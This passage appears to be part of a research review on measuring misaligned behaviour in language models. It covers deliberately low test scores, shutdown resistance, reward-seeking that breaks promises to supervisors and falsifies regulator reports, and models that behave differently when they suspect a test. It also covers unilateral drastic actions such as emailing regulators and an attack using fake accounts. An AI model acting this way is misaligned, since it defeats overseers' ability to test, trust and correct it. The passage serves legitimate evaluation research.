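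To test this, they wrote two clearer versions. Both left out the sentence about deployment and made the documentation longer. The first also marked the section on consequences as for developers only. The second moved that section into a changelog, with a note that the developers had removed it from the main text so that models would not see it, but that the policy still applied.

| Version | R1 scores 50% or less |
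|---|---|
| Original | 59.3% or 60.5% |
| Consequences marked "for developers" | 6.5% |
| Consequences moved to the log | 4.2% |

The rates in the clearer versions are close to how often R1 scores that badly when it has an incentive to do well. For OpenAI's o3, which other researchers had thought was protecting itself in a similar test, the rate fell from 31.6% to 0%.

Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. The drop is too large to ignore, and R1's own reasoning supports their conclusion. But each new version changed several things at once. Marking the consequences as meant for someone else or putting them at the bottom of a long file may also have made the models pay less attention to them. A stricter test would leave the consequences where they were and add one sentence asking the model to score as high as it can. If R1 still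 did well, the case for a misunderstanding would be stronger.

They describe a similar reversal in work by Palisade Research, in which models resisted being shut down. The instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers put shutdown first, the resistance disappeared, even when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced.

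Kroiz and colleagues built more than 20 environments and found other ways to create misleading behaviour. In one, the model has to describe every file in a directory. One file is a message in which an earlier copy of the model advises leaving that file out to avoid "corrective training". A model that follows the advice may want to avoid retraining, but the message supplied both the action and a reason for it. In another environment, the answer to a guessing game is in a file whose location appears in the game's code. A model that opens the file may be cheating, or may think this is the intended way to solve a puzzle.

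### Changing what the agent believes

All these experiments change the environment, and we have to guess the agent's beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the beliefs instead. In training, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both goals produce the same behaviour, just as seeking the coin and going right do. The researchers call it reward-seeking when a model acts on its beliefs about the grader.

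The simplest way to separate the two would be to state in the prompt that the grader wants something different from the user. But a model might not believe such an odd claim, or might recognise it as a test. In one example, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, written as if a certain claim about the grader were true. The documents described only what the grader and other parties wanted. They did not show AI models acting on that information, because the trained copies could then have imitated the behaviour.

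One such belief is not enough to identify the model's motive. If the documents claim that the grader prefers one of two equally good ways of writing a piece of code, and the model adopts that style, it may want to please the grader, or it may infer that users prefer the style too. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

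The solution is to set two parties against each other and then swap them. In the first copy's documents, the grader wants style f and the user wants the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the grader wants the opposite and the user wants f. Both copies then get the same task, and the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants it) − (rate of f when the user wants it).

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the user, and 0 for one that ignores both.

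Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They think this model had not learned its preference well, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

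The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. The invented documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished.

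| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the task unchanged, the belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the belief also made a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

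It was important to compare the two trained copies with each other, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. Someone who compared the original model only with the copy taught that its grader rewards finishing would have concluded that this belief made the model more honest.

The late version might have a larger gap simply because it absorbs documents better. If so, it should also react more strongly when the documents describe a conflict between users and the leadership, or between either of them and EU law. In experiments on coding style, the gaps between these parties changed little during training while the gaps involving the grader tended to grow, which is good evidence that the change concerns the grader.

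Because the researchers set the beliefs themselves, state-dependent utility is less of a problem here than in the corridors, and the difference between the copies gives some evidence of what the model values. But training on documents changes the network's weights, so the experiment compares two altered copies instead of probing a fixed agent, and the researchers have to assume that both copies still resemble the original. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

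A reward-seeking model that recognises a test of honesty has good reason to be honest in it. The late version of o3 sometimes reasoned about which test it might be in before deciding whether to keep its promise.

### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, complicates every experiment described here. Changing one feature of a scenario can also change how much it looks like a test, and the model may be reacting to that resemblance.

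Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. Threats have no direct effect on its behaviour, but they are common in tests, so adding one raises the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 20% to 60%. Its overall rate of misbehaviour therefore falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. The fall comes entirely from the added suspicion, but an evaluator would conclude that threats themselves make the model behave better.

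Järviniemi and colleagues looked for such effects in the Claude 4.5 models, which often wrote that they might be in a test. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of such remarks by at most a factor of two. Oversight and efficacy affected suspicion about as much, although they had little influence on unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers found these results surprising and hard to explain. In the most capable models, a reasoning tag common in published alignment tests also slightly changed behaviour, as one would expect if models had learned to associate the tag with tests.

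A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues, reporting on Mythos 5's attacks during the cybersecurity exercise, advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

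The latest British figure is 96%, the share of runs in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI ran the tests and describes them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often it acted differently as a result.

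Models also don't always write down their suspicions. In earlier AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only written remarks would have thought that evaluation awareness was falling. These percentages measure something different from the 96%, so 72%, 80% and 96% do not form a trend.

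Anthropic has tried to detect a model's unwritten awareness of being tested by examining its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results upwards or downwards.

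According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

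### Making tests more realistic

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in Petri audits. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

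To measure realism, the researchers showed the target a transcript of an audit and one of real use and asked which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the target chose the audit. If it could not tell the two kinds of transcript apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
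| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The targets also voiced less suspicion during the refined audits, although GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced any before. Despite this improvement, every model could still usually pick out the audit, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so more than 90% of the time.

The second method used DISH to run the target inside real product software. In coding audits, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, but the gains for three other models were not statistically significant. DISH alone did not reduce the suspicion models voiced. Combining it with critique refinement produced the highest win rate for every target in these audits. For Opus 4.7, voiced suspicion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 with DISH alone to 0.01 with both.

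The remaining difference may come from the tasks, since few real users ask a model to sabotage a competitor. To test this, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even then, neither method on its own brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. So the auditor's imitation of the surroundings is unconvincing even when the task is real.

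The refined audits were more realistic, but they kept less closely to the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5, where the rating for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Longer ordinary audits that used a similar amount of computing found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. The researchers still could not directly measure suspicion that a model does not express. The win rate shows whether a model can recognise an audit when asked, not whether it was thinking about this during the audit.

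In the more realistic audits, ratings of worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The models were less suspicious in these audits, but that may not explain the changes, because the scenarios were also longer and more gradual, with less obvious wrongdoing. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work, whereas ordinary audits tended to make such requests openly.

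Critique refinement therefore changes both the scenario and the suspicion, and the difference in behaviour could come from either. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an evaluator would have to change only the suspicion. Saying in the prompt that the situation is real probably won't work, because a test could include the same statement. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help with other tendencies that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. For example, an evaluator might train one copy of a model on documents implying that a certain kind of assignment is always a test, train another on documents implying that it is always real, and then give both the same assignment.
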